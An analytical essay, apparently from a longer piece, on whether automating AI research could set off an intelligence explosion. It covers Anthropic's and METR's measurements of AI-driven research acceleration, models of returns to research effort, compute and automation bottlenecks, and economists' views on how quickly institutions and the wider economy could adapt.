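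Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure. The scale runs from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where no human is in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development was at that level or above. At AL4, called "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Anthropic found no AL5 work in any area it measured.

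An AI that "leads" a task in this sense is still working on something a person asked for. The index measures how much of a task people hand over, not who decides which tasks are worth doing. Anthropic also compiled it from its own Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating, though the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for rating errors to explain.

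Anthropic tried to measure judgment directly. It searched real research sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Across 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

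The researcher was known to have chosen badly at all of these moments, so 64% is much less impressive than it sounds. In a footnote, Anthropic reports results for 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models did better at only about 20% of those. If researchers' decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with these scores would do better than the researcher about 42% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still useful for comparing models, because they were all tested on the same moments.

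OpenAI's data suggest that its agents make very few of the decisions about what to research. When OpenAI sorted the text its agents produced by type of work, high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. This measure slightly understates planning, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the code for the next one may take thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Its next target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and need less supervision.

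People disagree about how much this remaining human part matters. El Louadi argued that human researchers, not models, had originated every major architectural advance of 2023 to 2025. Anthropic replies to this kind of objection that such ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, agents could speed up AI research a great deal without having a deep idea. But that ordinary work also includes deciding which of a hundred possible fixes deserves a large share of the company's compute, and people still make those decisions.

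Judgment of this kind is hard to train because it may take months to find out whether a research project was worth starting. Records of past projects could help, since they contain both the idea and how it turned out. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI systems were, in some situations, more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. Picking the best idea from a list is easier than knowing what should be on it, but it is a large part of a research director's job.

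## Whether AI research done by AI would feed on itself

Even if agents could do all of this work, including the research director's part, progress would not necessarily speed up. That would depend on how much each improvement in AI helps to find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Good, by contrast, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

### Proportional gains

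The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument more carefully in a 2010 article, *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. He used "AI" for a machine of human level and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. The argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
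3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon afterwards.
4. So there will be AI++.

The explosion happens in the third step, which relies on Good's loop. Many small improvements add up to a huge one only if gains in intelligence bring proportional gains in the ability to design intelligence. Good assumed this without stating it, and Chalmers named it the proportionality thesis.

If every generation designs a successor 10% more able than itself, the machines are about 117 times as able as the first one after 50 generations. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21% more able than the first one.

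Chalmers considered this second pattern and thought it unlikely. He argued that fairly small differences in ability among people lead to large differences in what they design, since Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and an average person invents nothing important. This shows that ability matters a great deal when a big discovery is within reach, but it is little evidence of how much more ability the next one would take.

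In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, another philosopher, argued that good ideas get harder to find, as the history of chips shows, and that growth would have to overcome this for a long time to produce anything like AI++. He added that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in tasks such as chess. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, worked out in a blog post what would happen if designing machines followed the same pattern. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly T log T after time T, so it would rise only twentyfold between T = 10 and T = 100.

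The chess evidence is weaker than it looks because the same progress is exponential when measured on another scale. A feedback loop depends less on the rating than on whether each improvement arrives sooner than the last.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that self-improving systems are already common and do not improve explosively. Science, for example, produces better instruments and methods, which produce better science. Yet in his view discoveries arrive at a roughly steady pace, because each one takes more effort than the last. He also argued that intelligence depends on tools, culture and surroundings as much as on the brain, so these limit the gains from improving the brain alone.

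Better AI software adds researchers, as population growth once did, whereas a discovery in physics does not create more physicists. The feedback loop that Chollet found weak in science could therefore be much stronger in AI research. Thorstad and Chollet are right that each improvement gets harder, but the workforce also grows, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

### The ratio that decides it

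Chan and colleagues put this contest into an equation that economists use for research in general. A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. Leaving out a constant, the percentage growth rate of software quality is

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ / A^β

λ (lambda) describes what extra labour achieves, since doubling E multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If new researchers partly repeat what others are doing, λ is below 1. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, since each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β.

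While people do the research, E depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, E grows in proportion to A, because software that needs half as much compute lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β). The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research effort. Growth speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. This is the power equation from earlier with p = 1 + λ − β, so growth would be singular if r stayed above 1 forever.

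For their example, Chan and colleagues average estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of A makes growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Better software alone has recently doubled training efficiency about every 4.5 months, so the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 3.4 and the third 2.6. After eight or nine doublings, about 17 months from the start, progress is ten times as fast as today.

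The table compares this case with two others, one where r is exactly 1 and one where λ = 0.8 and β = 1. In the second of these, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before.

| Improvement in software | Time if r = 1.39 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold (5 doublings) | 14 months | 23 months | 30 months |
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 18 months | 45 months | 7.6 years |
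| 1,000,000-fold (20 doublings) | 19 months | 7.5 years | 38 years |

In the first column the times barely increase, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. The twentieth doubling would take 19 hours and the thirtieth just over an hour. No company could train or test a model that fast, so the equation must stop applying before then. Chan and colleagues accept that it breaks down in the limit, and that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches the physical limits of computing.

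The tenfold acceleration comes much earlier and requires a 500-fold improvement in software, which is large but not unheard of. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but nobody knows whether another 500-fold improvement is possible.

Even if r is below 1, AI research could become much faster when AI takes it over. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separates this initial jump in speed from any acceleration afterwards. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a day of one researcher's work takes half a million tokens, that is the equivalent of 20 million researchers (with a range from 2 million to 200 million), compared with the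 thousands of people that leading AI companies employ.

Their 17-month sum starts from today's pace and leaves out this initial jump in speed. Suppose that r is 0.8 but automation makes research ten times as fast on the first day. Progress slows from then on, but it takes 27 months to fall to today's pace, and in that time software improves 100,000-fold. The same improvement would take more than six years at today's pace.

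### How well anyone knows the ratio

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for the three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

The estimate of λ is also a little suspicious. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, even though we would expect some of the newcomers to duplicate work. A likely reason is that compute grew along with the number of researchers. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues give this as one reason r could be too high. If λ were 1 and β stayed the same, r would be 0.99 and the acceleration would disappear.

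Other errors can make the estimates too low. Most estimates look only at initial training and leave out better reinforcement learning and better tools for agents. They also assume that the number of researchers a model is worth grows in proportion to its capability. If some problems need one brilliant researcher and can't be solved by any number of mediocre ones, a gain in capability could be worth far more.

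Some errors could make the estimates either too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a subfield, which misses everyone in neighbouring fields whose work helped. Economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, while AI software more than doubles each year before any explosion begins.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted a different economic model to AI progress and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They take this as a reason to doubt an explosion, but it is not enough on its own, because ideas get harder to find in the 17-month example too. With β at about 1, each doubling of software quality would halve the growth rate if the workforce stayed the same size.

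### Whether the loop is strong enough today

AI research is only partly automated today. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this partial automation would produce self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback from AI into AI development, and others only to super-exponential growth or full autonomy (METR, 2026).

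In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
- **The gain in capability from efficiency.** Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.72 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index.
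- **The gain in research from capability.** This is the proportional increase in research effort that one more index point brings, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

Since the first two multiply to 6.5, the third has to be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. Equivalently, one more index point takes about 15% more efficiency, and keeping up the pace of progress from there takes about 15% more research effort. If the better AI supplies that much, progress continues at the same pace with no new people or chips, and if it supplies more, progress accelerates. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep up the pace.

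The actual gain seems to be less than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have required about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is very likely too high.

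They also expect the gain from each point to be rising. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely helped AI researchers, whereas going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them a lot. The average gain over 16 points can therefore be below the threshold while the gain from each of the latest few is above it.

The threshold is uncertain. The paper lists another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of training is included. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But the lower estimate, in which efficiency triples each year, fits the index better. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year, which should add about 10 points a year to the index. Tripling efficiency adds another 7, for a total of 17, close to the roughly 15 points a year that Epoch has recorded. Tenfold growth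 in efficiency would bring the total to about 25.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam is much more pessimistic about the loop. He thinks it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while a gain of 9% would have to be only about 1.7 times larger to reach a threshold of 15%.

Much of this difference could come from what counts as research effort. The 9% figure is based on counting a fourfold gain in people's own work as a fourfold gain in research as a whole. But research also needs compute for experiments, and better AI does not supply more chips. Researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour is a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total only 1.6-fold. The 9% figure then falls to 3% a point, and the loop would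 have to be about five times stronger, the lower end of Naam's range.

Naam also looks at how much AI can do without help. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, and results were no better in July than in the rest of the year. On METR's benchmark, Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. OpenAI's tasks are different and probably messier, so the gap does not measure how much METR's benchmark overstates AI's abilities. But it suggests that a feedback loop without people would be much weaker today than one in which researchers keep correcting the agents.

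### Two years of progress in one

New evidence came in November 2026 from METR, which had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the speed-up was 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

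One of Naam's arguments in September was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up, and METR's finding counts directly against it. The finding also surprised people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate was 1.7 times for public models alone and 1.9 when it included models that Anthropic had not released.

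A doubling of the pace is still not self-sustaining acceleration, because if the tools that made researchers twice as fast then stopped improving, progress would stay at the doubled speed. Anthropic's outside inputs have also been growing. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports critics' objection that the company's spending on compute is rising even faster than its models' abilities. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, which partly answers the objection but leaves open how much the compute for experiments contributed.

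Staff told METR that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Taken literally, a doubling would put the latest gains above Cunningham's 15% threshold if the newer model scored less than about five index points higher than Mythos 5. But the figures came from quick Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. If people worked 12 times as fast and models improved only twice as fast, most of the extra work was either not contributing to progress or being held up by something else.

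METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Infobae adds that METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

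Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

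### Compute for experiments

AI researchers spend much of their time testing their ideas, which requires chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A million extra automated researchers sharing the same chips could not run a million times as many experiments.

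Whether that matters depends on how far thinking can replace testing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this from how AI companies responded when the relative prices of labour and compute changed, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from their data that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

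For example, suppose that an experiment is useful only if it uses at least a hundredth of the compute of a company's largest training run. A company with enough chips for ten such runs a year can then do 1,000 experiments a year. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they improve the results of large and small runs alike, and each experiment still needs a hundredth of the largest run's compute. If a useful experiment instead only had to train a model to a fixed level of ability, doubling the algorithms' efficiency would halve the compute each experiment needs and so double the number of experiments.

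The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. Scaling laws let researchers predict the error of a large model from very small ones, so small experiments can be informative. But a method that Claude agents devised for weak models to supervise strong ones did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

The history of algorithms points to a related problem. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency in initial training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many of the best ideas, including the transformer design that language models use, paid off mainly because companies kept adding compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is

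C = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, and better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 raises C from 50 to 100, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips. If AI progress works this way, automated researchers could produce better algorithms that nobody had enough compute to use.

Researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute every year. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that make small training runs more effective, as university laboratories already do. It is unclear how well that search would go, since nobody at the frontier has had to rely on it.

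Companies can also respond to a shortage of chips by buying more. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute, which produces more capable AI. In Cunningham's model the strengths of such loops add up, so several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue added 0.4, the total would be above the threshold of 1. This explosion would involve hardware as well as software, so each round would have to wait for factories and data centres.

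### Long training runs and crowds of agents

Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is longer than the third doubling takes in the 17-month example. If every doubling needed a new three-month training run, progress could never be more than 1.5 times as fast as today, however many researchers there were.

A single training run can include several doublings' worth of improvements, so the limit is not very strict. Chan and colleagues suggest two more ways around it. Developers can keep improving the same model with further training, as they already do, and more efficient training lets a model reach a given level sooner. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far either could go. Ord showed that the generation time determines whether growth can be singular, but a company that put several years' worth of improvements into each three-month run would still have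 an intelligence explosion.

Adding researchers also helps only so much when one step depends on the result of another. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford and Epoch AI, argued in a July 2026 paper that research can be split up only so far, and that the standard equations may fail for very large workforces. Suppose a line of research consists of 50 week-long experiments, each depending on the one before. A million researchers would need about a year to finish it, the same as one researcher, though they could follow many other lines at the same time.

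Experiments with groups of agents have so far been discouraging. Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* finds that adding agents often speeds up solving a problem but does much less to make harder problems solvable. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts that repetition and friction will grow as companies use more agents and compute.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour to make training 1% faster. AI agents found their first improvements for much less, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending produced almost nothing. Tom Cunningham, who led the study, compares this to quickly picking all the apples within easy reach.

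The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and people had already searched the same small program for improvements many times. Agents might do better on a company's own code, where there are probably more improvements left to find. Even an agent that can find only easy improvements becomes useful again whenever someone creates something new to improve.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks, according to Noahpinion, that AI research resembles the mathematics AI is best at, with many discoveries that can be made through great persistence and knowledge of many existing techniques. He expects AI to improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, where models went in about three years from failing to add four-digit numbers to claiming a Millennium Prize Problem. The comparison works best for making code faster, because a computer can check the result in minutes, and less well for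 new training methods whose value shows only in a large model.

### The part that resists automation

Suppose AI could speed up the parts of a research project that now take nine-tenths of its time, while the rest stayed at human speed. If AI did its share ten times as fast, the project would take 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 of the original time, so it would finish 5.3 times as fast. If AI did its share a hundred times as fast, the project would finish 9.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would finish only 10 times as fast, because the remaining work would still take a tenth of the original time.

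The same arithmetic applies to the software that the researchers are trying to improve. If half of a model's compute goes to a process that AI can optimise and half to one it can't, perfecting the first process only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI works through the parts it is good at and then stalls on the rest. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

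Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues reply that the share of work left to people need not stay the same. According to the summary by Chan and colleagues, Davidson's group models software and hardware research together and finds that sufficiently fast automation of both could in principle trigger an explosion despite bottlenecks. Suppose people still do a tenth of the work this year, a twentieth next year and a fortieth the year after. The maximum speed-up then rises from 10 to 20 to 40. An explosion therefore depends on whether automation of the remaining tasks keeps up with the acceleration everywhere else.

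This is a good reply to the assumption that some fixed part of research will always need people. It does not show that the remaining share will keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks would resist automation or how much they would slow down the rest. Planning, which OpenAI's agents hardly do at present, is an obvious candidate for such a task. Even so, a permanent limit of ten would leave room for nearly all the acceleration in the 17-month example.

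## Whether people and institutions could adapt

Faster AI research would lead to a technological singularity only if it also changed the rest of the world too quickly for people to predict or adapt to the changes. That it would do so is the fourth premise of the argument from scaling. This premise could be false because new abilities take years to spread beyond the laboratories, or because people and governments learn to respond faster than they do now.

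### A century of change in ten years

In their Forethought paper, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse forecast a century of technological progress in a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the technology of 1925 to 2025 arriving by 1935. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific is in late 1925, and the first Moon walk is in mid-1929. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and three months later an atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had only a day to decide, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

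If people sped up as much as technology did, they would have just as long to think about each development, and history would take the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't speed up that much, so a tenfold acceleration of technology is like keeping technology at its normal pace and slowing everyone down. It would be as if people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day over the last hundred years.

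Institutional procedures take time, even when a technology is developed quickly. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has to announce meetings of its outside advisers at least 15 days ahead. Its advisers met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Even if an AI system had designed the vaccine in an afternoon, the vaccine would still have had to wait for that meeting.

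The forecast depends on how quickly AI's cognitive work is growing. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of people. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI's grows by about 2,000%, a 21-fold increase each year. At those rates, AI systems that did a thousandth as much research as people would overtake them in a little over two years.

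But research also needs equipment and experiments, and the paper predicts much less acceleration in particle physics and drug development than in mathematics or computer science. A decade might produce a century's worth of new software but far less than a century's worth of new medicines. AI advisers could also help governments decide faster, but they would help less with decisions that people have to make together, because parliaments would still have to debate and negotiators would still have to work out whether they trust each other.

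### Threats that spread faster than defences

Chan and colleagues worry most about cases where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In their example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads from person to person, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and inject each person individually.

Suppose cases of a new disease double every five days, and factories and clinics need 100 days to make a vaccine and give it to enough people. Without other measures, cases could multiply a million-fold in that time. If AI cut the design work from two months to a day, it would save many lives, but making and giving the vaccine would still take 100 days.

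Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence to be more evenly matched in cybersecurity, where both consist mostly of software. But somebody still has to install each fix, and a hospital with old computers may take months to do so.

The order in which new abilities arrive also matters, because a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus might come out before the safeguards against its misuse are ready. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed ones by four months. They mention that the spread of AI could keep any one company or state from becoming too powerful. But if the estimate is right, defenders would have only about four months between the first closed model with a dangerous ability and an open model that has it.

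The group has doubts about its own case. AI could become superhuman at mathematics and hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people more time. Even a system that was superhuman at everything might have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and official permission. And AI could speed up research on safety as well as on new abilities.

### From inventing a technology to living with it

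The best-known case against the premise comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity. They don't mean that its effects will be small. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI normal technology* (2025) quotes their complaint that both utopian and dystopian forecasts treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the April 2025 essay of that name, separates four stages:

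1. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model.
2. Companies turn the method into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code.
3. Early users try the products, for example by making simple apps for themselves.
4. People and organisations adapt to what the products make possible. Everyone might eventually use software made just for them.

Benchmarks measure the first stage, invention, and Narayanan stresses the big gap between a capable model and a useful product. Automated AI research would mostly speed up invention. If a technology takes two years to invent and eighteen to spread, inventing it ten times as fast shortens the whole process by less than two years.

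Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists things that could slow AI down in the same way, including regulatory approval, legal liability and the difficulty of reorganising a company.

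Advanced AI might be adopted faster than electricity was. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and advanced AI might help with its own adoption by learning how each organisation works and solving the problems that come up. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas an AI agent might be able to rewrite a company's old software and train the staff to use the new version. But it could not approve itself for use in hospitals or be held responsible when a patient dies. The slow adoption of electricity is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to office work but still quite a good guide to medicine.

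The LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It argues that slow adoption of today's systems, which still need supervision, is weak evidence about the adoption of systems that could do a whole job alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their minds as AI has improved. In *At a glance*, they list a June 2026 essay, "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't", and another from August on why agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The "won't" in the June title is a prediction, and it is much riskier than the observation that AI hasn't replaced software engineers as of 2026, given how quickly agents have taken over the writing of code.

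### Nordhaus's tests

Economists pose the question more precisely by asking whether AI could make the whole economy grow much faster. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year. At that rate, the economy would double in less than four years, compared with about 35 years at 2%.

The cost of computing fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. The economist William Nordhaus argued that the effect on growth depends on how easily computing can replace labour and other inputs. If it can replace them easily, growth could rise without limit. If it can't, even almost free computers would have little effect on the economy, because people would still need food and other things that software can't replace. He worked out how each possibility would affect economic statistics and checked American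 data up to about 2015.

| What a singularity would bring | What the figures showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | No clear answer | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Owners of capital get a rising share of income | Their share rose by almost half a point a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly than output | Negative |
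| Information technology becomes a larger part of all capital | It did, though slowly | Positive |
| Gains that official statistics miss in computing show up in other industries | There was no broad sign of them | Negative |

The two positive results were also a long way from a singularity. In Nordhaus's simulation, the acceleration becomes obvious when owners of capital receive about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. The share of information technology would take more than a century to reach that level.

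These dates extend trends that began before modern language models existed, and the final version of the paper came out in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they are a poor guide to what happens if AI starts replacing labour quickly. The tests are more useful as a warning system. Nordhaus thought that the statistics would change well before workers lost most of their share of income, which would leave time to decide how to divide the proceeds. Whether that would be enough time depends on how fast the change happens, since people would have two or three generations to adjust if it took 80 years but only two presidential terms if it took eight.

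### The weakest link

Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers have not made everyone vastly richer because the tasks they don't do limit how much people can produce. He points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. A computer can solve a set of equations instantly, but somebody still has to decide which equations are worth solving. Jones calls these limiting tasks "weak links."

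Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, write this as a formula for total output, Y, where Yᵢ is the output of each task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They assume that it is below 1, which makes every task essential. If σ is 1/2, for instance, the formula becomes Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …), and an unlimited amount of one task merely removes one term from the sum.

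The table describes an economy with fifty equally important tasks, all done by people until machines start doing some of them in unlimited amounts. It shows how many times larger total output becomes when σ is 1/2. The increase depends heavily on whether the people who used to do the automated tasks move to the remaining ones.

| Tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
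|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 25 of 50 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 45 of 50 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 49 of 50 | 50 times | 2,500 times |
| 50 of 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Most of the gain comes at the very end of automation, so an economy could automate half its work without any explosion. The last column also shows that automation adds much more to growth if people can retrain quickly.

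Jones and Tonetti fitted a fuller model to American data. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. They do not mean the infinite incomes literally, and they call the results preliminary. They asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, a step they describe as "heroic".

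The faster scenario would seem slow only to people who expect a singularity. In an investor's blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth in that scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in less than six years. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will come sooner than Jones assumes. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), weak links are the main reason economists and AI researchers disagree so widely about growth.

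Jones's point about risk matters most for adaptation. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but its dangers may come sooner because damage to one link can break a chain. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could help someone hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory. The economy could therefore keep growing at 2% a year while attackers used AI in ways that governments could not keep up with. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that abundance is imminent, but it offers much less protection against the threats that worry Chan and colleagues.

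### What had changed outside the laboratories by 2026

AI has spread among workers faster than earlier technologies did. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), 40% of American employees say they use AI at work, twice the share in 2023. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two.

American firms have been slower. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reported that the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, half of all firms would be using it in a little under five years. Much of the difference is probably because an employee can start using a chatbot in a minute without asking anyone.

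Large companies are further ahead in adopting AI, but it has not clearly raised their profits. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on their operating profits stayed at 37%.

Software is a good place to look for early effects, since programmers adopted AI sooner than most people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. With a 180% increase, each release took about twice as much coding activity as before.

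Weak links could explain this, because a program also needs testing, design and customers. Some of the extra code may also be of little value, or belong to small programs that people write for themselves and never release. If any of these explanations is right, an eightfold increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge is weak evidence of how quickly other people's lives will change. Cunningham and colleagues' models also allow AI to improve faster and faster at AI research without improving nearly as much at other valuable work.

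Young workers may be the first group to have trouble adapting. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was putting people out of work across the economy. The gap could also have other causes, such as companies hiring fewer beginners after a boom.

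The pace of change matters even when the total number of jobs holds up, because people can't change careers every few months. A student who began a four-year computing degree in the autumn of 2022 chose it before GPT-4 was released. By graduation, METR's time horizon had risen from a few minutes for GPT-4 to at least 16 hours.

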